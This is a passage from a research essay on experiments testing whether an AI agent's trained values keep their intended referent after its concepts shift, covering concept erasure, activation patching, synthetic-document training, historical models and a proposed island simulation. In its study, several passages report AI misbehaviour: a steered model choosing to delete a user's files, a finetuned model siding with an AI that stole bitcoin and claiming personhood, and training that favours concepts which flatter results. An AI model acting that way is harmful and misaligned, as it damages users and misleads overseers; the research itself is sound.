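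If the farm agent still treats distressed calves after the erasure, it may be using these nonlinear traces. The experimenter can look for them by training a nonlinear classifier on the erased activations, and can repeat the erasure at every layer. The result is easier to interpret if the agent stops treating distressed calves and erasing an unrelated concept has no such effect. In that case, any remaining traces were not enough to keep the agent treating them.

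A projection can also remove too much. Distress usually accompanies injury, so erasing distress may leave the agent less able to recognise injury. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a variant called SPLINCE, which gives the same linear guarantee but preserves the relation between the activations and a chosen task label. The experimenter could use it to remove distress while keeping information about which calf has a wound.

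### Swapping activity between two texts

Activation patching, which Meng and colleagues used to find where a model recalls facts, can swap concepts as well as restore them. The experimenter writes two descriptions of an operation on a calf that differ only in what the drug does. In the first, the drug stops only movement, and the agent postpones the operation. In the second, the drug stops pain, and the agent goes ahead. The experimenter records the agent's activations at one layer and one token as the agent reads the second description, then substitutes them at the same point as it rereads the first. If the agent now goes ahead, the substituted activations carried the information that its choice depended on.

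Researchers call this an interchange intervention. They usually score it, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) does, by the share of patched runs in which the model gives the answer that matches the text the activity came from.

Swapping all the activity at one point may carry over more than the concept. If v is a direction of length 1 that represents whether the calf will feel pain, the experimenter can exchange only that part:

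h′ = h₁ + v vᵀ(h₂ − h₁)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the activations on the first and second descriptions. Distributed alignment search learns such directions. It starts from a hypothesis about which variables the model uses and adjusts the directions until swapping the activations' components along them produces the behaviour the hypothesis predicts.

### Imitating elimination, merging and splitting

Erasing the concept of distress imitates an elimination only imperfectly. Someone who reads that animals feel nothing acquires a belief about distress, but an agent with the concept erased can no longer tell which calves the question is about.

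The experimenter can imitate a merger by patching the activity for damage signals over the activity for distress whenever the agent reads about a distressed calf. This turns one category into the other, but the experimenter can merge them more evenly by using LEACE to erase only the difference between them.

Some models have merged categories without experimental intervention. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) asked models to rate sentences whose grammar and moral content varied independently. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop −3.77, and that of a sentence about paying for clean water projects 9.29. Many models also rated objects as worth less when they appeared in a description of a harm.

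Cho and colleagues then reversed the direction that separated good deeds from bad ones, because removing it had not reliably weakened the model's moral ratings. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between the model's valuations of objects and their real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer, so the intervention partly undid a merger. However, reversing the direction distorts the model's moral concept rather than removing it.

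To split a concept, the experimenter needs two directions that can vary separately. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) provide some for pain in *The Pain Axis*. In 25 models, they took the average activations on sentences about pain and subtracted the average on sentences about fear, anger, bodily sensations and other controls. They then tested this direction on descriptions of injuries that the person could not feel. On a standardised scale, sentences about pain scored about 0.7 to 0.9, while descriptions of unfelt injuries scored between −0.4 and 0.3, still above the other controls. The models therefore already distinguished felt pain from injury, though not completely.

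How far pain can be split into two directions depends on the comparison text. Tagliabue and colleagues made a second pain direction from more rigidly worded sentences, and it leaned further towards bodily damage. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.61, where 1 means identical. Removing the part one direction shares with the other leaves √(1 − c²) of its length, where c is the similarity, so 0.79 remains here. When the researchers built both directions using only neutral sentences for comparison, the similarity rose to 0.92, and 0.39 of the length would remain. An experimenter could therefore find two well-separated kinds of pain mainly because of the chosen controls.

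The direction may also be the wrong one to erase in an agent that works on a farm. It responded more weakly to pain described in the third person, and it scored lower when a user described a migraine or a broken arm than it did in casual chat. If an experimenter erased it and the agent kept treating calves, the agent would most likely be representing other creatures' pain elsewhere in the network. Any such method can separate only concepts the network already represents, so it can't give the agent a category it has never learned.

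### Which concepts a moral choice depends on

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, found that models' moral choices mostly don't depend on a concept of morality. The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differed morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and other pairs that differed in prudence, manners, taste or evidence. Five people checked that each pair differed by the intended standard. In 14 models, the researchers ran the worse phrase of each pair while patching in the output of one attention head (one unit of a layer's attention) from the better phrase.

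In each model, Liga and colleagues had already identified the ten heads that best distinguished moral prompts from controls. On the new pairs, these heads accounted for as much of the total effect for manners or prudence as for morality. Removing them reduced the models' preference for the better version by a fifth to a quarter. It also reduced the models' distinction between acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37–39% in 400 scenarios from an existing ethics benchmark, compared with 1–3% for ten randomly chosen heads.

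The models could usually identify which standard was at stake. In 81–92% of cases, they favoured the standard that the human judges had chosen when completing "is a matter of". In eight of the smaller models, Liga and colleagues removed the direction for the moral standard at one layer, or replaced it with the direction for another standard. The preference for the better version of a moral pair fell in seven of the eight, but only by 2–11%.

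The preference therefore relied heavily on general evaluative mechanisms and only slightly on the category "moral". If this holds for agents, a shift that merged morality with manners might leave most of their moral choices unchanged. That would be a mild version of what the robustness view predicts, though the choices would persist because they barely depended on the category. The evidence comes from next-word probabilities after short phrases, which are quite different from an agent's decisions about what to do.

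The study also shows that poorly matched controls can make such experiments misleading. In every base model, at least 86% of attention heads had larger effects on the original moral prompts than on the original controls, so a simple comparison would have suggested that nearly the whole network was specialized for morality. Most of the difference disappeared in a pilot whose controls had the same wording and answer options as the moral prompts.

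Concepts of other minds may be similarly general. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied how models answer questions about people with false beliefs. A group of attention heads in the middle layers tracked any mismatch between a representation, such as a belief or an out-of-date photograph, and the current state of the world. The paper leaves open whether the models also have machinery specific to beliefs. Removing those heads to test whether an agent's honesty depends on its concept of belief would also impair its understanding of photographs, so the experimenter should test the agent on both.

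### States the network never produces

Patching can combine activations that don't occur together naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural activations for some category lie within a circle of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives the point (r, r), whose distance from the centre is about 41% greater than the radius. They found that three common methods produce such unnatural activations. Some are harmless, because the difference doesn't affect later layers. Others activate pathways the model doesn't normally use, and may still produce the behaviour the experimenter hoped to see.

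*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites an earlier result from Makelov and colleagues. Patching one direction in a feed-forward module lowered a model's preference for the correct answer by 46.7%, but patching the module's entire output didn't lower it at all. The direction had its effect by activating an otherwise dormant part of the network. Other researchers reply that such effects can still be meaningful.

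The pain direction illustrates the danger. Tagliabue and colleagues added it to the activations of Qwen 2.5 32B, which they had first finetuned to stop it from denying that it had feelings. The model then chose a button that permanently deleted the user's poems and family photos over one that did nothing 75% of the time. It did so 13% of the time with a random direction of the same size, and never without an intervention. Insults and gaslighting naturally raise activity along the same direction, but the model never chose deletion in 560 trials across 140 such conversations. With the direction added, it also often named the harmful button both when asked which was better to press and when asked which was worse. The intervention seems to have disrupted the model's choices in a way that its representation of pain, at its ordinary strength, does not.

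There are partial remedies. *reward-lens* (2026) describes software that measures how far each patched activation lies from natural ones. The software flags a distant activation as suspect if patching it produces at least a tenth of the original difference in the model's output. Grant and colleagues used an extra training penalty to bring patched activations closer to natural ones in a 7-billion-parameter model, without losing accuracy. For the farm agent, the experimenter should also swap the whole activation at the same point. If swapping only the distress direction has a much larger effect, the result probably comes from a dormant pathway.

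### Nowhere for the value to go

Even a perfect erasure would do little to show which of the two views is right. Suppose the agent loses its concept of distress and stops treating distressed calves. Supporters of the fragility view would expect this. Supporters of the robustness view would expect it about equally, because they think that values move to whatever replaces an old category, as molecular motion did for the old concept of heat, and erasure provides no replacement.

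Swapping in another concept doesn't solve the problem, because replacing distress with damage signals in the activations gives the agent no reason to think that damage signals are what distress really was. If the agent then neglected distressed calves, it would be acting on false information about them.

The experimenter could instead erase the old concept in an agent that already has new ones. One agent reads the textbooks on pain, and another reads the ordinary-words version. The experimenter then erases the old, undivided concept of pain in both, using a method like SPLINCE to protect any information each agent has about the two new categories. Suppose the second agent now guesses which calf to treat, while the first still treats the distressed one 80% of the time. The first agent's value would then have reached the new category, as the robustness view predicts. If the first agent also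 guessed but could still predict which calves were distressed, that would be some evidence for the fragility view. However, the old and new concepts overlap, and there may be no clean way to erase one and spare the other.

These interventions can show directly whether a value-laden choice causally depends on a particular concept in the world model. Before any shift, the experimenter could swap damage signals and distress separately to find out which of them already controls the farm agent's choices. If damage signals do, the agent never had the intended value, and there is no point in giving it the textbooks. Repeating the swaps after the shift would show whether control had passed from one concept to the other.

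Researchers can also ablate a concept during finetuning, as Casademunt and colleagues did in 2025. If the experimenter erased damage signals at every step of the farm agent's training and restored them afterwards, the agent would be more likely to learn to value distress. The experimenter would have to derive the projection that erases damage from other texts, such as descriptions of numb injuries. Damage and distress always coincide in the training cases, so a projection derived from those cases would erase both.

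Nonlinear traces matter more here because training can teach the network to use them. EleutherAI's *oracle leace* presents a version of LEACE that uses each example's true label. EleutherAI warns that this version can increase the nonlinear information about a concept while removing the linear information, and therefore recommends the ordinary version for training deep networks. An agent that still favoured the wounded calf after such training might have learned to recover the damage signal from the nonlinear traces the projection left.

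## Shifts imposed by experimenters and shifts a model makes itself

In most of the designs so far, the experimenter chooses the new categories and puts them into the agent or its world. The fragility view, however, is mainly about a capable system that revises its own concepts because the old ones no longer work well. Suppose nobody gives the farm agent any textbooks. It keeps records on thousands of calves and predicts how each will recover, but its predictions keep failing for calves it has recorded only as "in pain". It starts to record damage signals and distress separately, its predictions improve, and after a few months it hardly uses the old category.

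It ends up with the same two categories as the agent that read the textbooks, but gets there differently:

| | Textbooks | The agent's own revision |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the change | The text asserts the new categories | Predictions failed under the old one |
| Link between old and new | Whatever the writers included | The agent has to re-sort its old records |
| Values during the change | Not in use | The agent treats calves throughout |
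| Pace | One training run | Months, perhaps with sudden steps |

The colour-changing island is somewhere between the two. Erasing a concept is further from self-revision than the textbooks are, because it provides neither reasons nor a link.

Having an agent act on a value while it revises its concepts could help or harm. An agent that treats calves during the revision will meet the borderline cases early, when people can still correct it. But if developers reward it for reducing pain, training will also favour concepts that make its results look good, such as a concept of distress that covers only what its drugs relieve. An agent that gets its categories from a textbook doesn't face this pressure.

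### A revision that brings its own translation

Imposed shifts may make values look more fragile than they are. An agent that revises its own concepts needs to keep what it learned under the old ones. The farm agent has years of records that mention only "pain", and to keep using them it must work out which ones refer to damage and which to distress. That requires something like de Blanc's map φ, which the agent could then also use to translate its values. An agent that gets its new categories from experimenters may never build such a map.

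Theoretical computer science offers a recent human example. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve it grows exponentially with n. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis, on which hundreds of other results depended. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, soon showed how to restate such results. They use a hypothesis from 1990, which they prove equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time proportional to

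2^(n^(1−ε))

for any constant ε above zero. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) gives the running time of Anthropic's algorithm as at most 2^(c · n · log log n / √log n), for some constant c. This exponent grows more slowly than n but faster than n^(1−ε), so the algorithm refutes the old hypothesis without touching the weaker one. The usual method for proving that other problems are hard still works, but it gives weaker bounds.

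This only partly supports the argument. People who wanted to keep the old results wrote the translation separately, after the refutation. An agent needs a translation for whatever it still has to predict, but not for everything its designers want it to protect. For example, the farm agent could re-sort its records of recoveries and leave its old rule about pain unchanged. The hypothesis was also much easier to translate than a category would be, because it was a belief stated in categories that everyone kept.

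### Concepts that people can already read

Imposed shifts may also make values look safer than they are, because experimenters can only write textbooks about categories they understand. Damage signals and distress have English names, and pretraining text already connects each to things people care about. A concept a system invented itself might have no name and no such connections.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that this is more likely with some concepts than others. Once a system can reliably pick out dogs or chairs, the essay argues, there is little reason for those concepts to drift, since there may be no better way to predict what counts as a dog. It describes alien concepts as very likely in fundamental physics and mathematics, where people also keep replacing their own. It also predicts that an AI will invent many concepts for particular tasks, as people invented "pawn" for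 chess.

Yudkowsky orders the concepts differently, placing electrons among the safer ones and treating reflective concepts as the least safe. A value about calves may be fairly safe if the essay is right, because a calf is the same sort of thing as a dog. But if Yudkowsky is right, the concept of a calf's welfare is not safe, even if the concept of a calf is.

People can sometimes understand concepts that a model develops itself. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. According to a Bau Lab reading list, Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero and used them to improve people's decisions. Chess makes this easier, though, because people and AlphaZero share the board, the rules and the goal.

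### Traces of narrow training

Training on a narrow set of documents also changes a model in ways that broad experience probably would not. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues examined 33 models that researchers had finetuned for narrow purposes, 20 of them with SDF. They ran each finetuned model and its original on 10,000 ordinary texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these averages into words, and added scaled versions of them to the finetuned model's activations as it answered unrelated requests. With this addition, a model trained on false baking advice responded to a request for a joke with a method for baking cakes.

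An AI investigator that had these results and could send the models five prompts identified the general subject or purpose of the training in 91% of cases. Without the results, it did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. All the documents in a training set share a subject, so a model can predict them better by keeping that subject active all the time. When the researchers removed the trace from three small models, all three got worse at predicting the training documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

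An agent retrained only on textbooks about pain is therefore a poor stand-in for one that reached the same categories through ordinary training. Mixing ordinary documents into the retraining makes it a better stand-in. Adding one for every ten synthetic documents reduced the traces substantially, and with equal numbers of each, the investigator usually failed. But a small Llama model also learned the false facts less well with mixed training, and Minder and colleagues can't be sure that mixing removes every side effect.

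An imposed change may also affect only part of a concept. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) compares the year a model gives when asked with the year implied by the verb tenses it uses. Models learn the implied year in pretraining, and it resists both prompting and fine-tuning. They learn to state a year only in post-training, and the stated year is easy to change. No existing method updated both years together.

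### Watching concepts form during pretraining

Some developers release checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during pretraining. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) tracked features, patterns of activity that respond to a recognisable kind of input, through 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models. Most features began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Around then, the directions representing them turned almost at right angles to their earlier ones, then rotated more slowly. Some features appeared abruptly and others gradually, and complex ones tended to peak later. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) describes feature emergence as a structured lottery rather than a gradual refinement.

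Some features lose importance during training and later regain it. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measured how much each feature helped a model match verbs to their subjects. In a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, a feature that detects the noun "woman" was relatively important after 1 billion tokens of training, much less so after 4 billion, and important again after 286 billion. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) found that what a feature responds to in an image-and-text model can change completely during training. An experimenter who tracked a feature only by its position in the network could therefore think a concept had survived when another had replaced it.

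There is also evidence that part of a model's structure settles very early. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, identified about 50 unusually stable features in each of two small Pythia models. After the first 1% of training, 73% of these features were already present in the smaller model and 59% in the larger. Removing all of them from the finished smaller model raised its prediction error by 0.90 nats (a nat is about 1.4 bits), compared with 0.57 for a similar number of less stable features and roughly zero for narrow ones. However, most of the increase came from removing features that track low-level matters such as byte boundaries, so the result is weak evidence about when a concept like pain settles.

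These studies tracked concepts but not values. To add a value, an experimenter could take a checkpoint that doesn't yet distinguish damage from distress, briefly train it to prefer relieving pain, and resume pretraining. The model would then form the two concepts in its own way from ordinary text. Because that much further training might erase the preference even without the new distinction, a second copy should serve as a control and resume on the same text without the passages that distinguish damage from distress. Early checkpoints can't work as agents, so the test would have to use simple choices between two sentence completions.

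### Carrying a historical model forward

A model trained only on old text could go through changes of category that people once made. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, and a "modern twin" built with the same architecture and amount of computation but trained on web text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on text from 1700 to 1913.

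An experimenter could give such a model a value and then continue its training on later text, in order of publication. Around 1900, for example, doctors diagnosed many exhausted and anxious patients with neurasthenia, a supposed weakness of the nerves. Western doctors later largely abandoned it and divided such patients among other diagnoses. The experimenter could train the model to prioritize neurasthenia patients, record that the value is meant to refer to their suffering, and then train the model on the medical journals of the following decades. The experimenter would then test whether the model still prioritizes the same kinds of patient when their notes use only the later terms.

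The journals would contain the doctors' actual reasons and their disagreements about how to reclassify old cases, none of it written by an experimenter. The modern twin would be a useful comparison because it learned both vocabularies together. If the twin learned the same value and then chose the right patients more often than the historical model did, the cause might be the order in which the historical model learned the categories, but experimenters would have to rule out differences in the text the two models were trained on.

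The model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes training that comes closer to having a model revise its ontology for reasons. The developer trained a model on text from before 1900 and then on physics texts, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for explaining why 19th-century physics fails to account for observations such as the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay. The model had to work out why the old theory failed, but the developer chose the contradictions and already knew what conclusions they led to. A similar exercise could present the 1913 model with patients whom the diagnosis of neurasthenia fits badly.

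Later knowledge leaks into historical models through misdated documents and modern introductions, and the 13-billion-parameter model learned some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Post-training can add further modern influence. Levine and colleagues used a modern Claude model as a judge, and an earlier version of their model wrote in listicles after post-training. Luo and colleagues were stricter and accepted a training response only if its words came from a historical source passage or a short list of function words.

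The models are also weak. On a set of easy science questions, the 1913 model scored 43%, compared with 77% for a modern model with 4 billion parameters. The conflict cases would have to be simple enough for the 1913 model to understand.

### New proofs and new concepts

Long research tasks may give agents more opportunity to develop their own concepts. Anthropic describes a research version of Claude that tried 650 ideas on the Riemann hypothesis, none of which worked. When a staff member asked it to try again, it coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half and found a new lower bound. Anthropic also published the model's own explanation of how it reached the result, but the working records would be better evidence for a study of concepts than an explanation written afterwards. Researchers could search them for notation the agent introduced and check whether later steps relied on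 it.

A surprising result doesn't have to involve a new concept. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) overturned a hypothesis from 1999, but its conclusion uses only terms computer scientists already had, such as variables, satisfying assignments and running time. Its proof could still contain a new concept. An internal Claude model found the result, and a version in the proof language Lean confirms that it is correct but doesn't show which ideas are new. The paper's web page lists human understanding of it as "some parts".

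One sign of a new concept is that it proves useful elsewhere. *Lowered crossover points* applies the same recursion to a related problem, counting the assignments that satisfy exactly j clauses for every j, and so refutes a second hypothesis. But that refutation already followed from the original result, so this is weak evidence. Another sign is that the proof becomes much harder without the concept. The evidence suggests that isn't true here, since *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites a November 2026 paper by Mazor and Pass with "elementary refutation" in its title. If people can reach the theorem by elementary means, it doesn't depend on an idea that only a machine would have had.

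The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* reports Zahavy's argument that language models can choose among known explanations, as a doctor does when diagnosing symptoms, but can't invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words. The proof about 3-SAT doesn't settle whether he is right, because it answered a question that people had already posed. If he is right, researchers who follow language-model agents will find few ontology shifts that the agents make themselves.

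To learn about values, the experimenter would need an agent whose research concerns something it is meant to protect, as the farm agent's study of recovery does. The experimenter can't write the conflict cases until the agent has produced its new categories, but should record the intended referent at the start.

### Values that change under reflection

Ngo's account of value systematisation suggests that a system that revises its concepts may also reconsider its values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* found that reasoning can change a model's stated values. But those models were answering questions and may not have been examining whether their values were good. The extra reasoning may just have introduced different considerations.

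To isolate the effect of reflection, an experimenter could show the farm agent two of its own decisions that seem inconsistent, such as treating a calf but ignoring a lamb in the same condition, and ask what it thinks it should care about. A second copy would reason for equally long about how to carry out its existing rules. Both would then face the same forced choices about animals that neither had discussed. A larger change in the first copy would suggest that questioning the value had an effect beyond that of the extra reasoning.

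The experimenter should repeat this with twenty fresh copies that can't see one another's reasoning. If most of them arrive at the same revised value, the model probably has a stable tendency toward it. If they reach different values, the revision depends mostly on chance, and one copy's thoughtful account of its new value is a poor guide to what the next copy will conclude.

Reflection in a conversation also leaves the weights unchanged, so a new copy starts from the old values unless it receives notes or developers train on the reasoning. Either would let one round of reflection build on the last. The experimenter could then have some agents reflect using only the old concept of pain and others using the new categories of damage signals and distress. If the value moved much further in the second group, the new categories would have contributed to the change, even though no one had told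 the agents what to value.

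## Which designs could separate the two views

To separate the two views, an experiment has to meet five conditions. It must change the agent's categories and not only its beliefs, and the experimenter must be able to verify the change. The experimenter also has to know what the designers meant the value to refer to, and the agent must have learned the value in training rather than from an instruction. Lastly, the views have to give the possible results clearly different probabilities, or the likelihood ratio will be close to 1. No design meets all five in its usual form:

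| Design | Changes categories | Change verifiable | Referent known | Value from training | Views differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | Can, but rarely has | Partly | If the subject is invented | Yes | If the shift is deep |
| Editing one fact | No | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Redescribing valued things | Yes | With difficulty | Disputed | Yes | If the persona stays the same |
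| Simulated worlds | Mildly | Yes | Yes | Rarely | If the value is trained |
| Erasing or swapping concepts | Only existing ones | Mostly | Depends on the task | Yes | Hardly |
| Updating a historical model | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |

Documents can describe new categories as easily as new facts, though nearly all the claims that researchers have implanted with documents used existing categories. Redescribing pain or promises is an attempt to replace the category itself, and a historical model would go through shifts that people really went through. Simulated worlds produce milder shifts, because today's agents already have concepts for most of the changes they can discover. An edit gives a familiar subject a new property but leaves its category unchanged. Swapping activity inside the network is better at changing which situation a model acts on than how it divides up the world.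 In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), researchers replaced the activity for a few words with activity from a different situation, and the model then behaved as if it were in that situation.

A few questions can verify an edited fact, and a simulator can generate as many new test cases as the experimenter wants. Probes can confirm an erasure, except for nonlinear traces. Beliefs trained through documents are harder to check, because a model can pass every test of a belief and still learn from its old associations. After a redescription, a model that has adopted a detached persona can give much the same answers as one whose ontology has changed. A historical model can be compared with a modern counterpart, but its weak abilities and the later knowledge that leaked into its training make any check less certain.

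Only a simulator records exactly which creature or substance the designers meant, although documents about an invented subject can come close. After an edit, the test cases can state every relevant fact. For an intervention inside the network, the right answer is as clear as it is in the task the intervention disrupts. Designers interested in neurasthenia could list the patients they meant, but somebody would have to judge which later diagnoses match. People disagree about what matters in pain or a promise, so the experimenter has to decide or rely on a panel.

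Simulated worlds usually supply a goal in the prompt, so they test how well an agent interprets instructions. In the other designs, the value normally comes from training. Both views predict that an agent will act on an edited fact and that erasure will disable a value that cannot attach to anything else, so those results would not separate them. The remaining designs can separate the views under the conditions in the table.

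### Published proposals and a pilot

*Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, by the research group Aether, proposes two experiments on ontology shifts. One would take a model trained only on old text, tell it about a later philosophical breakthrough that bears on values, and see whether it works out the implications. The experimenter would vary how strongly the prompt hints at them and also try fine-tuning. Unless someone records beforehand what should happen to the model's values, this experiment measures the model's insight more than whether a value still refers to the same thing.

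The other experiment would use synthetic documents to teach a model that explorers have discovered a new kind of animal on the Pitcairn Islands, then test whether the model values this animal's life about as much as other animals' lives. The model already has the category "animal", and both views predict that it will extend its concern to one more member. The experiment would therefore work better as a control, although Aether presents the discovery as an ontology-changing fact.

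*Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* reports a pilot that changes what counts as a member of a valued category. The pilot used 6,903 documents to teach Qwen3-32B that, in 2027, a research consortium classified advanced AI agents with lasting memories as moral persons. The model scored highly on Slocum and colleagues' tests of belief depth. On 50 questions about an AI that had stolen bitcoin from its user, the share of answers siding with the AI rose from almost nothing to 38%. Putting the same account in the original model's prompt had a larger effect. In longer simulated conversations about AI welfare, the trained model argued for AI personhood and applied it to itself. It behaved much like the original in five other scenarios, including one about deleting a long-running AI service.

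A footnote to the pilot raises the question of whether an AI that gave AI welfare as much weight as human welfare would have new values, or would have kept its old concern for moral persons and changed its mind about who they are. The pilot can't settle this, partly because its documents included the idea that the AI systems' interests create claims on people, and so taught part of the value along with the category. Also, nobody had recorded whether the model's concern for persons was meant to include AIs, and all the conversations came from a single trained model.

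### One island and five arms

A combined experiment could use a simulator to provide the known referent and still instil the value through training. Suppose the experimenter reuses the example of blue and yellow creatures and trains agents on thousands of islands where colours never change. In half of the training runs, the agent is rewarded for keeping alive a rare lineage whose members are nearly always blue. In the other half, as in the medicine version, it is rewarded for protecting creatures with naturally blue skin. A few creatures are born with an unusual colour for their lineage, so the two rewards differ in cases that the agent already has the concepts to understand.

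Each agent must then choose correctly in new cases of this sort before the experiment continues. *Do LLMs Learn Our Preferences or Just Our Behaviors?* shows why. Ashkinaze and colleagues gave models examples that always expressed kindness formally and fairness casually. When the researchers broke this link, the models followed the intended value less often than chance, although they chose correctly when told which option embodied which value. Those models learned from examples in a prompt, so training might work better, but the experimenter shouldn't assume it.

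Every training run that passes supplies a copy for each of five arms:

| Arm | What the copy receives |
|---|---|
| Documents | Field guides that treat colour as a stage of life |
| Own discovery | Thirty days on an island where tagged creatures change colour |
| Facts only | Equally surprising field guides about diet and floods |
| Style only | Field guides in the same prose about rocks and tides |
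| Untouched | No documents, and thirty days on an island where colours never change |

The style-only arm is necessary because training on text from another ontology may change how a model talks more than what it believes. De Bernardis (2026), in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on astronomy from before Copernicus. The model became much more likely to explain the sky with spheres and epicycles. But the share of answers that put the earth at the centre stayed fairly stable both among those that used spheres and epicycles and among those that sounded modern. A much smaller model, trained from scratch, made fewer earth-centred statements after training on the astronomy (1.9%, down from 3.3%) and more ambiguous ones (54%, up from 41%). The island experimenter should therefore score an agent's vocabulary and its beliefs separately.

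*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* found that long experience can change an agent even when nobody is trying to persuade it, so the untouched copy spends thirty days on an island.

Agents can already revise a world model without being told to. In *EvoBelief* (2026), an agent had to open a locked door in a small grid world, and the key that worked changed without notice halfway through 40 episodes. The agent solved most episodes both before and after the change. But it only had to learn a new fact, which key worked. The island requires more than that, and some copies will probably fail.

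The discovery copy keeps what it has learned in its notes, whereas training on the field guides changes the other copy's weights. If their choices differ, this could be the reason. A small extra group that reads the field guides in its prompt would help test this, and the pilot on AI personhood suggests that this group could behave quite differently from the one trained on them.

To test Ngo's account of reformulation, the experimenter needs two versions of each shifted arm. In one version, lineage explains most of the creatures' behaviour, such as what they eat and where they nest. In the other, this behaviour depends on life stage, which can be seen from their colour.

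### Checks before scoring

Researchers should look at the conflict cases only after the agents have passed three checks. First, the agent has to use the new categories, for example by following a creature that knows where food is hidden after the creature has changed colour. Second, the agent has to write down what kinds of thing exist on the island. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent that keeps such a record, listing objects, their inferred types and relations, and its candidate goals. The record makes a shift easy to see, but an agent can write down a category without using it to plan.

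The remaining check tests later learning. A separate copy of the agent trains on cases in which members of the rare lineage resist a fever, whether they are blue or yellow at the time, and other creatures don't. An agent that thinks in terms of lineage and life stage should learn this from a few examples and apply it to new individuals, while one that still thinks in terms of blue and yellow kinds should need more examples. The test compares the copy's accuracy on new individuals after, say, 20 examples with that of the style-only copies. Because the creatures are invented, the new ontology mostly adds associations, and training on documents seems to add associations better than it overrides old ones.

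Such a test can reveal things that questioning the model does not. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* shows that a model can pass all standard tests of its outputs and still become severely misaligned after a single harmless update.

All five arms then face the same conflict cases. Each case states every creature's parents and natural colour, so a control agent can understand it too. That agent sees a yellow creature with rare parents as another odd birth. The experimenter calculates each copy's referent score, the share of understood cases in which it protects what the designers meant.

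### Reading the results

These invented scores show the patterns that would matter most. Each is an average over the runs trained to protect the lineage and those trained to protect blue skin:

| Shifted, intended concept explains more | Shifted, other concept explains more | Facts only | Style only | Untouched | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 88% | 90% | 90% | 91% | Robustness view |
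| 60% | 58% | 89% | 90% | 91% | Fragility view |
| 88% | 30% | 90% | 89% | 91% | Reformulation |
| 61% | 60% | 62% | 63% | 91% | None |

The second row supports the fragility view more strongly if some runs stay near 90% and others fall to near 10%, because this split suggests that chance decided where the value ended up. In the third row, the value moves to whichever concept is more useful for prediction. The fourth row suggests that reading field guides on any subject damaged the agents or changed their persona. If the style-only agents kept their score and the facts-only agents did not, the amount of surprising information probably caused the change.

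The first row is weak evidence if the shifted agents failed the later-learning test, because they may never have applied their values to the new categories. Dropping only the runs that failed could bias the comparison, because the remaining agents may be the most capable ones. The experimenter should report the scores with and without the failed runs.

The documents and discovery arms may also give different results. If only the agents that read the documents lost the referent, that would support the idea that an agent builds a translation while revising its own concepts. It would favour the robustness view for shifts that agents make themselves, and suggest that experiments with imposed shifts overstate the danger. It would be more worrying if only the agents in the discovery arm lost the referent, since capable systems will presumably make most of their shifts themselves.

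### How many training runs

Testing each copy on 200 conflict cases can fix that copy's score to within a few points, but it does not show what another training run would have produced. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) cautions against counting 200 questions as 200 training runs. Jose and Stastny treat evaluation samples as the unit for the error bars in their main graph. They say this can understate the variation between runs, so they repeated the analysis with one score per run.

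Their permutation test works as follows. Suppose the documents made no difference. The five runs without them and the four runs with them are then just nine scores, and every way of dividing nine scores into groups of five and four was equally likely. There are

9! / (5! × 4!) = 126

ways to do this. If the real division gives the largest difference of all, the p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008. No result from nine runs can be more significant than that, however large the difference. When Jose and Stastny left out the blackmail measure, two comparisons gave p-values of 0.016 and 0.024, which correspond to 2 and 3 of the 126 divisions.

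A tenth run would not lower the smallest possible p-value. Ten runs can be divided five against five in 252 ways, but a two-sided test counts both the most extreme division and its mirror image, so the minimum is 2/252, which is again 0.008. This limit matters when an experiment makes several comparisons. Under the Holm correction, a common safeguard, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons. A p-value of 1/126 is low enough for six comparisons but not for seven.

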